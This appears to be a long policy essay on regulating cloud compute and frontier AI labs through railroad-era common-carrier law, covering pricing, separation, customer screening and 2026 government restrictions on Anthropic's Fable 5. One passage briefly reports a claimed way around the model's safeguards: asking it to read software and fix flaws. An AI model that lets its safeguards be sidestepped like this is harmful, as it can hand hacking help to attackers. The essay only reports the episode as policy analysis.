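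Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* notes that competition authorities, including those in France and Britain, have consistently identified technical restrictions, bundled software, egress fees and large discounts as obstacles to competition. But officials have been slower to impose utility-style duties. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) points out that EU law requires energy and telecommunications companies to separate their networks from their services and give others fair access to them, but has no equivalent for the cloud.

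von Thun and Colville, in *Taming the Hyperscalers*, think Europe could begin with its existing Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". They want faster designation of AWS and Azure, an investigation of Google's cloud, and eventually separation. The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. In the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, the Institute warns that this law will fall short unless it confronts the three companies' dominance.

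The U.S. House antitrust subcommittee investigated the cloud market in 2020 and considered several bipartisan bills on digital platforms, but Congress did not pass them.

### Public compute

A government can also offer compute itself. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public cloud that would compete with the private ones, and cite a Japanese plan for a state-backed supercomputer that AI companies could use. The Open Markets Institute proposes a smaller role for public compute, which would hold sensitive government data and serve researchers, nonprofits and start-ups that the market neglects. The institute would also move government contracts away from the three largest companies.

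A university group that studies AI safety might gain more from a public cloud than from any other remedy. A public cloud could charge researchers less or nothing, whereas equal treatment doesn't help a customer who can't afford the posted price. But a government would have to buy the same scarce chips as everyone else. It might instead rent capacity from Amazon or Microsoft. Narechania and Sitaraman could not tell from the plan for the National AI Research Resource, an American research cloud, how much of its computing would come from private companies. If most of it did, the program would help researchers but also increase the sales of the companies it was meant to compete with.

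### Labs with their own data centers

Because Ramzanali's bill exempts private clouds, Meta could train frontier models in its own data centers without taking on any of the bill's duties. Google would have to separate its public cloud from its Gemini models, but the company that kept Gemini could apparently build private data centers for it.

Ramzanali defends the exemption mainly as a practical matter. A better defense is that a company that builds its own data center takes nothing from a start-up's supplier, and if it used to rent, it frees capacity for others. This is true of buildings and power equipment but less true of chips. When chip factories are fully booked, every processor that Meta buys is one that a cloud company can't rent out.

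The exemption could also reduce the supply of compute for rent. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and needs only 80,000 this month. If it rents out the other 20,000, it becomes a cloud provider under the bill, whatever its size, and may no longer own its models. It would do better to leave the chips idle or use them itself. This is a realistic possibility, since SpaceX/xAI and Anthropic are already cloud providers. A minimum size for separation would fix much of this, as would an exception for companies that rent out only spare capacity.

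### Cloud credits and railroad rebates

Nie and colleagues compare cloud discounts with the secret rebates of up to 50% that railroads gave Standard Oil. The comparison fits fairly well for committed-spend discounts, which are private deals for customers who promise to spend large sums. Cloud credits, which can be spent on computing time, are different because cloud companies often give them to small customers such as start-ups, students and researchers.

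Critics object that cloud credits reach customers just when they are choosing a system they may use for years. Smaller cloud companies can't afford to give away as much, and some credits require customers to promise not to use another provider. Ramzanali's bill would ban both credits and committed-spend discounts.

A hypothetical start-up shows who would gain from a ban on credits. It needs 50,000 chip-hours in its first year and, if it survives, 200,000 in its second. A large cloud company charges $4 per chip-hour but offers a $150,000 credit. A smaller one charges $3 and offers no credit. Switching between them costs $250,000.

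| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the credit and stay | $50,000 | $800,000 | $850,000 |
| Use the smaller company from the start | $150,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| Take the credit, then move | $50,000 | $850,000 | $900,000 |
| The same, if moving costs only $50,000 | $50,000 | $650,000 | $700,000 |

The credit leaves the start-up worse off if it succeeds but better off if it fails in the first year, as many do. A founder with only $60,000 has no real choice. The last row suggests portability rules as a less drastic remedy than a ban. If they made moving cheap enough, the start-up could use the credit and then leave, and a ban would only take away its cheapest compute. But portability rules can lower fees much more than they can lower the cost of retraining staff or rewriting code, so credits might still lock in some customers.

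Banning private discounts could weaken price competition, as the ban on rebates may have done among railroads. If Microsoft privately offers a lab 20% off, it may win the lab from Amazon. But if it has to offer the same cut publicly to every similar customer, Amazon can match it that day. Microsoft would then lose revenue for little gain, so it may decide not to cut the price at all.

Supporters of a ban have two good replies. Antitrust law would still forbid cloud companies from agreeing on prices, whereas railroads eventually won an exemption for their rate bureaus. Posted prices would also help smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave show customers that they are cheaper, though how much this helps depends on whether they have chips to rent. Companies have little reason to offer discounts during a shortage, so a ban would affect prices most once they had built more capacity than they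 could fill.

Ramzanali's bill goes further than these arguments require. He objects to private discounts, but the bill would also ban volume discounts that a company publishes and offers to everyone. Google, for example, has advertised discounts of about 56% on some AI chips for three-year commitments. A long commitment can save a cloud company money because it knows how many chips to buy. The Interstate Commerce Act allowed different prices when circumstances differed, and a cloud law could do the same for published discounts that reflect real savings.

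### Effects on AI safety

These proposals would do little directly to make AI models safer. None requires testing a model before release or limits what a lab may train. Ramzanali's bill would make cloud companies verify certain foreign customers, but it would drop a proposed duty to report the training of large AI models. The bill's direct benefits are for security and reliability. The Department of Homeland Security would treat the cloud as critical infrastructure, which would let the department track important data centers and share warnings of attacks. The Open Markets Institute's audits and stress tests could also reduce the risk that a failure at one company disrupts hospitals or airports.

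Some of the indirect effects would be larger. A cloud company with a stake in a lab loses both a customer and part of its investment if it cuts the lab off for dangerous conduct. After separation it would lose only the customer, so it might be somewhat more willing to cut the lab off.

But the neutrality rule could make a cloud company less willing to cut off a lab, since the lab could sue for triple damages. Ramzanali describes the rule as protecting lawful and reasonable uses of the cloud, but his bill doesn't include those words. The bill also stops cloud companies from using private information about customers for business decisions unrelated to running the cloud. A company that noticed a suspicious training run could be unsure whether it was allowed to act on what it had seen.

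Narechania and Sitaraman suggest using the cloud to stop dangerous users, because nearly everyone depends on it. A government could make cloud companies liable for harm their customers cause, or require customers to have a license. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that such rules might make it harder for new companies to enter the market. More competition could also make dangerous users harder to stop. With three large cloud companies, a government has three main places to look for a dangerous training run. If the utility rules succeeded and customers could move easily among thirty companies, a developer that one company refused could quickly try another.

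## Whether a regulator could set a price for compute

The utility proposals mostly do not regulate prices, but the ICC also began without a clear power to set rates and gained one in 1906. Critics of railroad-style rules for technology companies expect those regulators to gain the power to set prices too.

### Wilson's warning

*Remembering Regulatory Misadventures*, a speech by then FTC commissioner Wilson (2019), drew three lessons from the ICC and from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938. Duties that sound simple, such as nondiscrimination, are very hard to apply. A regulator needs to know exactly what problem it is solving, why its remedy is the best one and what it may not do. Even well-meant regulation can cost consumers a great deal.

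The first of Wilson's three railroad examples is the commodities clause of 1906, which she considers a poor remedy for abuses that antitrust law could correct. The other two are rate disputes from the 1960s. The Southern Railway had developed a more efficient grain car and wanted to cut its rates by 60%. The Commission allowed only 53.5% because the lower rate would have hurt barges, and by Wilson's account customers paid too much during the four-year dispute. In 1965 the Commission stopped two railroads from matching what barges and trucks charged to carry steel from Pittsburgh to Kentucky. The Supreme Court upheld that decision and commended the Commission for avoiding a rate war. The airline board was no better, and even refused to let TWA put sleeper seats in first class. Between 1974 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of a flight from New York to Los Angeles fell from $1,442 to $268,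 though more efficient aircraft probably account for some of the drop.

In an article for the Journal of Antitrust Enforcement, Wilson accuses supporters of railroad-style rules of "sudden amnesia" about the harm such rules caused. In the rate disputes and the airline cases, regulators kept prices up or held competition back. These cases are strong evidence against price floors but much weaker evidence against a price ceiling or an equal-treatment rule. Wilson could reply that Congress also started with modest duties and then added powers in 1903, 1906, 1910 and 1920, and she would be right about that. A ceiling on compute prices would also have problems of its own, which the railroad cases don't show.

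### A tariff for a $10 billion cluster

Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a cluster, a large group of linked chips, that lasts five years and costs $1 billion a year to run. The regulator allows a 10% return on the capital the company has not yet written off. Under the cost-of-service formula, the first year's revenue is $4 billion, made up of $1 billion for running costs, $2 billion for depreciation and $1 billion for the return. Suppose also that the same amount of compute sells for $4 billion on the market in the first year, and that its market price then falls 30% a year as better chips arrive.

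| Year | Capital not yet written off | Allowed revenue | Market value of the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.00 billion |
| 2 | $8 billion | $3.8 billion | $2.80 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.96 billion |
| 4 | $4 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.37 billion |
| 5 | $2 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.96 billion |

By the fifth year the output sells for slightly less than it costs to produce. The regulator allows $18 billion over the five years, but the output sells for only about $11.1 billion on the market. If customers are free to leave, the owner never recovers its investment. The regulator could protect the owner by stopping newer clusters from charging less, as the ICC did with truckers.

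An investor who foresaw the 30% decline would want about $6.2 billion in the first year and accept about $1.5 billion in the fifth. The tariff in the table is therefore too low in the first two years and too high afterward. A regulator could fix this by letting the company write off more than $4 billion in the first year, but only if the regulator guessed the rate of decline correctly.

Now suppose a shortage doubles the market price in the first year. The cluster's output is worth $8 billion, but the ceiling still limits revenue to $4 billion. If the cluster supplies a billion chip-hours, each sells for $4 instead of the market price of $8, and customers ask for more hours than the cluster can supply. Someone has to decide who gets them, and if the owner decides, it might favor its largest customers or its own AI lab. Anyone who gets an hour at $4 can also try to resell it at $8. SemiAnalysis'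 *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that renters were already subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026, when there was no ceiling.

With chip factories fully booked, a higher price would not have produced many more chips that year, so the ceiling does little immediate damage to supply. It reduces supply later, because an owner that takes the full loss in a glut but can't collect the gain in a shortage will earn less than 10% on average and will build less.

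### What chips have actually rented for

Prices at first fell at close to the assumed rate of 30% a year. In the index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, or about a third a year. But one-year contracts for the same chip then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and chips for rent without a contract sold out.

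A regulator that extended the old trend from October 2025 would have forecast a price of about $1.19 an hour for a one-year contract in October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in the middle of that month. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the forecast would have been less than half the index price.

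星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose about 60% in the year to November and mentions tighter credit as a possible cause. The newer B200 cost 28% more on the spot market than in May but only 14% more on two-year contracts, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Customers who sign for two years may expect the shortage to ease, and there are signs that it has begun to. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and SpaceX cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by more than a quarter, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

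Even the current price is uncertain. In the week that H100 transactions averaged $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis, which sells price data and helps arrange rentals, points out that most chips are rented under private contracts of six months or more. The companies that publish price indexes can't see the contracts of the largest players, such as Google and Meta, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. The indexes rely on smaller clouds, whose prices move more. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle barely changed their rates while small providers cut theirs. A regulator could at least demand to see the private contracts, much as the ICC gained control of the railroads' books in 1906.

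Owners and investors also disagree about how long a chip lasts. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives three answers: seven to nine years physically, six in company accounts and three according to skeptics. The hardware is durable. Only six of the 1,056 Nvidia chips in one research cluster were replaced, over about five months for the newer chips and two and a half years for the older ones. CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips that date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. But a working chip may earn very little. Zeoli thinks chips earn most of their money early, which no hyperscaler's depreciation schedule reflects.

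Cloud companies now prefer a long depreciation life for their equipment because it raises their reported profits. Under a tariff they would have reason to argue for a short one, since in the example above a three-year life allows $5.33 billion in the first year, compared with $3.67 billion for a six-year life.

### "Fair value" and the sixteen-year argument

Railroads and their regulators had a similar dispute over what the track was worth. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), a case about Nebraska's freight rates, the Supreme Court's measures of "fair value" included the original cost, the money spent on improvements, the present cost of construction, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, and its probable earnings under the proposed rates. The last two are circular because they depend on the rates the regulator is trying to set.

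Each side favored whichever measure of the railroads' value helped it. Prices had fallen by the 1890s, so William Jennings Bryan, arguing for Nebraska, wanted to value the railroads at what they would cost to rebuild, while the railroads preferred what they had originally spent. After the First World War prices were much higher, and the two sides switched positions. Cloud companies would probably do the same. In 2025, with rents falling, they would have wanted their chips valued at the original price. A year later, some might have preferred the replacement cost.

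The Valuation Act of 1913 was supposed to provide the property values needed to set railroad rates. In 1929, the Supreme Court set aside an order against the St. Louis & O'Fallon, a short coal-carrying railroad, because the Commission had not given weight to current rebuilding costs in valuing the line. Congress repealed the rule for recapturing excess profits, which had depended on these valuations, in 1933. If a compute cluster lasts five years, three successive clusters would be retired during a sixteen-year inquiry.

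A modern regulator would not have to repeat all of this. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Supreme Court stopped requiring any one method of setting rates and asked whether the overall result was reasonable, which let commissions value assets at their original cost. A cloud company also has recent invoices for its chips, whereas railroads had bought much of their land decades before anyone valued it. Chips that Amazon and Google design for themselves are harder to value, because the regulator would have to decide how much of the design cost to charge to cloud customers.

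### The incentive to overbuild

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that limiting a company's rate of return can distort its choice of inputs. If the allowed return is higher than what investors require, every extra dollar of capital earns a small surplus. The company then uses more capital, and less of everything else, than the cheapest method of production would need.

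Suppose investors in the cluster would accept an 8% return and the regulator allows 10%. The company needs more capacity and can either buy $1 billion of chips or pay engineers $50 million a year to make its software more efficient. The engineers would cost customers $50 million a year and earn the company nothing, because the tariff passes wages through without adding a return. The chips would cost customers $300 million in the first year, with $200 million for depreciation and $100 million for the return. That return is $20 million more than shareholders require, so the company buys the chips.

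Economists who looked for this effect in American electricity companies got mixed results. Regulators can refuse to count unneeded equipment when they set prices, and when they are slow to adjust prices, a company keeps what it saves until they do. If the allowed return is too low, the incentive reverses and the company builds too little. But AI engineers constantly find ways to get more work from the same chips, so a rule that rewards buying more chips instead would be unusually wasteful.

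### Hours, tokens or tasks

A regulator would also need a unit. In December 2026 S&P Global began publishing 16 daily price assessments for four kinds of Nvidia chip, as 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports. It quotes them both per chip-hour and per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

Whether there seems to be a case for regulating the price of compute can depend on whether the regulator looks at chip rents or token prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices plunged, partly because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator tracking rents would have seen a reason to step in, even though token prices suggested healthy competition.

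A ceiling on the price of tokens would be easy to evade. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens to complete a tax form, for a total of 20 cents. Another costs $5 per million but uses 60,000 tokens, for a total of 30 cents. A ceiling of $5 per million would ban the first model, even though it completes the form for less.

A price per task is closer to what customers care about. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest open model of a given ability completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. But a regulator can't write a tariff for every possible task, and it would have to decide when a model had done a task well enough. Chip-hours are the easiest unit to measure, as long as each kind of chip has its own price, and they would work for cloud services. The price war among models suggests that models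 don't need a tariff yet.

### Price caps, or rules about terms

Supporters of regulation can argue for a price cap instead of cost-of-service pricing. In 1983 the economist Stephen Littlechild proposed one for British Telecom, which was about to be privatized. From 1984 the company's average price for its main regulated services could rise each year by no more than inflation minus three percentage points. If the company cut its costs faster than that, it kept the savings until the next review, so it had no reason to buy equipment it didn't need.

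For compute, the yearly reduction in the cap would have to be closer to 30 percentage points than three. A cap that fell 30% a year would have matched the H100's price fairly well until late 2025 and then caused severe rationing. The regulator could instead tie the cap to a market index, for example by letting customers challenge any price more than 50% above the index. That would leave most prices alone but protect customers who can't easily move to another cloud.

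The Staggers Act has a similar safeguard, set at 180% of the costs that vary with traffic, but it would not suit compute. If the example cluster's entire $1 billion running cost counts as variable, the threshold is $1.8 billion, less than half of what the owner needs in the first year.

A regulator could instead leave the price of a rental to the market and regulate its other terms. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found that sellers could demand longer contracts and larger prepayments, and that some would no longer rent out a single server. These terms may matter more to a start-up than the price. Renting 64 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each costs about $1.3 million, and a typical 25% prepayment requires about $330,000 up front. A regulator could limit prepayments, protect the right to sublet, or require large cloud providers to keep some capacity for short rentals.

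If a regulator limited contract lengths and deposits, sellers would probably charge more, because long contracts and deposits protect them if rental prices fall. But a regulator can check a contract's length and deposit without knowing what a chip will be worth in three years. Rules about terms, with a loose price cap for customers who can't switch sellers, therefore look much more workable than a full tariff.

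### Whether cheaper compute would be more dangerous

A lower price lets a lab train more on the same budget. With $1 billion, it can buy 250 million chip-hours at $4 each, or about 357 million at $2.80. If the lab is building something dangerous, it may finish sooner. The price cut also helps a university group that tests models for dangerous abilities, but the lab can buy far more of the extra hours.

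Whether a price ceiling increases total computing depends on supply. While chip factories are fully booked, a ceiling mostly changes who gets the existing chips. That could still affect safety, depending on whether the chips go to a careful lab, a careless one or a hospital. Over several years, a strict ceiling would discourage new data centers and might slow AI development, while a generous allowed return would encourage overbuilding and speed it up. The strict ceiling could therefore be safer, but only by making compute scarce for everyone.

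Setting deliberately high prices for compute would be a poor way to slow AI development. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools return five to ten times their cost. If so, rental prices would have to rise a long way before customers cut back. The estimate comes from an enthusiastic user of the tools, but the chips did sell out as prices rose. Customers with the least money, such as academic safety researchers, would drop out before the labs with the largest training runs. The regulated price also would not apply to Google's and Meta's use of chips in their own data centers.

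## Who must be served and who may be refused

A high price for compute keeps out customers who can't afford it, whether or not they are dangerous. A cloud company could instead check its customers and refuse only the dangerous ones. But the law of common carriers exists largely to stop companies from choosing their customers, so a duty to serve customers seems to conflict with a duty to screen them.

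### The provider as gatekeeper

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for screening. Governments learn about powerful models mainly from the labs' own reports, which may not be reliable, but the company that runs the data center can observe some of the work directly. Governments already require banks to verify their customers and block illicit transfers, and airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

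Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles, which would cut into a duty to serve by different amounts:

| Role | What the provider does | Effect on a duty to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and attack | None |
| Record keeper | Records who used how much compute | Little, if it keeps the same records on everyone |
| Verifier | Checks identities and whether a customer's work follows the rules | Adds a condition that customers must meet |
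| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | Allows the provider to refuse |

Much of this needs only the data that a provider already collects for billing. The amount of computing in a training run is roughly

**chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually used**

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and trains a model at 40% of that speed. The training run reaches 10²⁶ operations after 145 days, or about 12.5 million seconds. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, used that figure as its threshold for reporting a model to the government. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $190 million, so few customers could afford one.

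The same data show much less about what the model is for. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably distinguish large-scale training from everyday use of a finished model. But without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not check what data the model was trained on or whether the lab had tested it for dangerous abilities. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, none of which would see all of it.

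Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to a company's own data centers, so that a lab could not avoid them by calling its computing internal. Ramzanali's bill exempts those data centers from the duty to serve, but the case for exempting them from safety checks is much weaker, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if Google trains it in-house.

They expect little harm to competition because the checks would apply only to customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But those customers include the cloud companies' main rivals in AI, and a provider that verifies a rival's training run learns when the rival is building a large model.

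### Know-your-customer rules in late 2026

A know-your-customer rule requires a company to verify customers' identities before serving them and to keep records. The United States still has no general rule like this for cloud computing. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, explained that the rule would also cover foreign resellers and would let the government restrict malicious users' access.

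The proposal rested on two executive orders, including Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted as of March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finished it since. Even if finalized, the rule would not have covered an American customer renting enough chips to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record and verify those customers too.

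A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The government already restricted shipments of such chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to get around those restrictions by renting the chips in a third country.

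This export control works partly as a know-your-customer rule. A start-up registered in Singapore may have a parent company in Shenzhen, and the data center's operator has to find that out before it rents out a large cluster. But the license requirement depends on where the customer comes from, so it would not stop a reckless lab in Texas from renting the same cluster.

### The nuclear waste that railroads had to carry

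The legal duties to serve and to screen customers conflict less than they seem to. A common carrier only has to accept lawful, reasonable requests, and it could refuse a request from someone who won't give a name on either ground. A provider that asks every large customer for the same documents isn't discriminating against any of them. Ramzanali lists neutrality and customer checks among the policies his bill combines.

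The harder case is an identified customer who wants something legal that the provider considers too dangerous. Railroads had this problem in the 1970s with nuclear waste. Power plants needed to ship spent fuel and less radioactive waste, such as contaminated work clothes. Twenty-two eastern railroads carried these materials under private contracts but left them out of their published rates. A typical contract let the railroad stop service at will and limited its liability for accidents. It also required special trains of fewer than five cars, running slowly over chosen routes.

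A federal energy agency and several electric utilities complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1976, and the Commission ordered the railroads to publish rates for carrying radioactive waste. The railroads argued that they were unfit to carry it and called their own safety records "lamentably poor". They challenged the order in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit and lost in *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1979).

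The court approved the Interstate Commerce Commission's (ICC) position that a railroad could not refuse material that met the standards of the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A railroad that thought the material was too dangerous to move at all had to take its case to those two agencies. It could also ask the ICC to approve stricter handling on its own line, such as special trains, but not looser handling. It had to show that the stricter handling was just and reasonable, and the state of its track and the number of people living along it would count as evidence.

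The decision is limited because the Commission had ordered the railroads to publish rates, not to carry any particular shipment, and because the court relied on their long history of hauling the waste. The court noted that a railroad had no duty to carry silver and goldware if it had never carried them before and shippers had a more suitable alternative.

Still, the decision suggests how a cloud company could be both a common carrier and a gatekeeper. The government would decide which training runs are too dangerous, and the company would check its customers against that standard and refuse those who failed. Heim and colleagues describe a similar role for providers as enforcers, who would cut off customers that break the rules or lack a required license. The arrangement also resembles the railroads' explosives bureau, whose inspectors checked shipments under federal authority.

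The arrangement depends on a safety standard. The Commission barred railroads from arguing that a cargo was too dangerous, but only if federal safety regulations already covered that cargo. No federal agency has set a standard for dangerous training runs comparable to the rules for spent fuel. If Congress imposed a duty to serve before a standard existed, someone else would have to decide which runs were too dangerous. Under Ramzanali's bill, that could be a judge hearing a rejected customer's lawsuit.

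Refusing a customer does not always remove the danger. The Commission found that moving nuclear waste by truck instead of rail would take more trips, increase the chance of an accident and expose more people to radiation. A lab that one cloud company turns away may find a less careful company abroad, which is why Heim and colleagues think other countries would have to adopt similar rules. But the waste already existed and had to go somewhere, whereas nobody has to train a dangerous model. The court gave weight to the country's continuing need to move the waste, and a lab would have trouble showing a comparable need.

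After the railroads lost, Conrail, one of the 22, commented on a 1979 NRC rule, urging the agency to require special handling for dangerous radioactive shipments, to be arranged with the carrier for each move. That put the safety question before a safety agency, where the court thought it belonged. Shippers later complained that railroads in the South and West were charging too much for the same cargo. The railroads replied that the higher rates reflected added costs, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1989 decision in *Union Pacific Railroad Company*. A duty to serve unwelcome customers therefore also needs some check on prices.

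### Permission to release a model

No law makes AI labs serve everyone who wants to use their models. In 2026, however, the federal government began to influence who could use the most powerful ones. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. The government had not published the framework behind this system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether labs could share them with other governments.

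The framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they work with the government to choose those partners. The order describes all this as voluntary and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

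Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both versions of its newest model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the public version, according to the Brennan Center (2026), and Mythos 5 was the model it was based on. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

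In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that defenders used this ability every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check who was right.

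The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls a 2018 export control law the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about selling chips to particular Chinese customers, but never one that covered every foreigner.

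The Commerce Department lifted the controls after less than three weeks, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on June 26 it released it to a small group of partners instead. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, goes further and describes the partners as vetted by the government. OpenAI also said that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

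Conner argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that these steps together amounted to licensing. The center is liberal, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June post by the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. The sequence of events supports them. One lab lost its models after launching them, and two weeks later another agreed to hold back its own and waited for approval.

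Anthropic said it had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If so, cooperation did not protect it from the action against it, which Conner presents as a threat to companies that do not cooperate. In that case, the system also gave companies less certainty than a license would, because a licensed company at least knows that it may proceed. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reported. Even the weak Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887 had to explain its findings in a written report.

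A separate Just Security article argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. But courts can protect a company only if it sues, and a lab that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to comply and negotiate.

Labs have also refused customers for reasons of their own. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in 2024. In June 2025, Anthropic cut back access for Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. That August, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms, but still allowed access for safety evaluations. A month later, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. A lab could not refuse customers this way with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, the numbers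 that make up the trained model (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### Four refusals

The *Akron* decision suggests a test for refusals by cloud companies and labs. A provider may refuse a customer only under a safety rule that a public authority has published in advance. The provider may add stricter conditions if a regulator approves them and they apply to all similar customers. The customer must also be able to appeal to someone other than the provider.

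Suppose a lab that competes with Google's Gemini models asks Google's cloud for 20,000 chips. The lab has proved its identity and met whatever public safety rules apply to its work. Under the test, Google may not refuse the lab for being a competitor, or for doing work that Google considers too dangerous when the lab has met those rules. Google may refuse if it has no free chips, but only if its own lab waits in the same queue.

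The test does not settle whether Google must buy more chips. In 1916 the Supreme Court held that the Commission could not order the Pennsylvania Railroad to acquire more tank cars. Nobody in that case had accused the railroad of sharing out its existing cars unfairly. A year later Congress gave the Commission power over the supply of cars. In 2026 a regulator could probably demand no more than fair sharing of chips, since the factories that make them are full.

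Suppose an unidentified customer wants the same 20,000 chips for 145 days and pays through a shell company. The provider has good reason to refuse, because it cannot tell whether the November rule requires a license for this customer. If the buyer turns out to be an American company with no foreign parent, neither the November rule nor the stalled 2024 proposal would give the provider a ground for refusing.

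An identity check would therefore catch a customer who wants to hide but not one who openly plans something reckless. The provider could ask for stricter conditions, such as proof that the customer will test the model for dangerous abilities before using it. *Akron* allowed railroads to seek such conditions from their regulator, but compute providers have no equivalent regulator.

The test is harder to apply to models. Suppose a lab turns down a security researcher who wants to use a model with strong hacking abilities to look for flaws in hospital software. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad, so honest researchers probably run into them. But the researcher's request may look exactly like an attacker's. Inspectors can check a container of spent fuel for leaks, but a lab asked to find flaws in software can't see what the user will do with the answer.

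A rule about who may use the model would work better here than a rule about which requests it may answer. The government could publish what a researcher must show, such as her identity, her employer and the software owner's permission. The lab would then have to accept anyone who qualified, though it could keep records of what she did. Anthropic already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Under the June order, the lab and the government instead choose early users in private talks. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, but not independent researchers.

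Conner's more alarming example is that secret selection could let the government approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He does not claim this has happened, but without published criteria the Democrats could not easily show that it had.

A full duty to serve still seems premature for AI models. Railroads had to carry nuclear waste partly because shippers lacked a good alternative, whereas a researcher can often try another lab or an open-weight model. Accepting an attacker could also be a serious mistake, because the lab can close the account but can't take back what the attacker has already learned. Publishing the criteria for access and letting researchers appeal refusals would give them much of the benefit at less risk.

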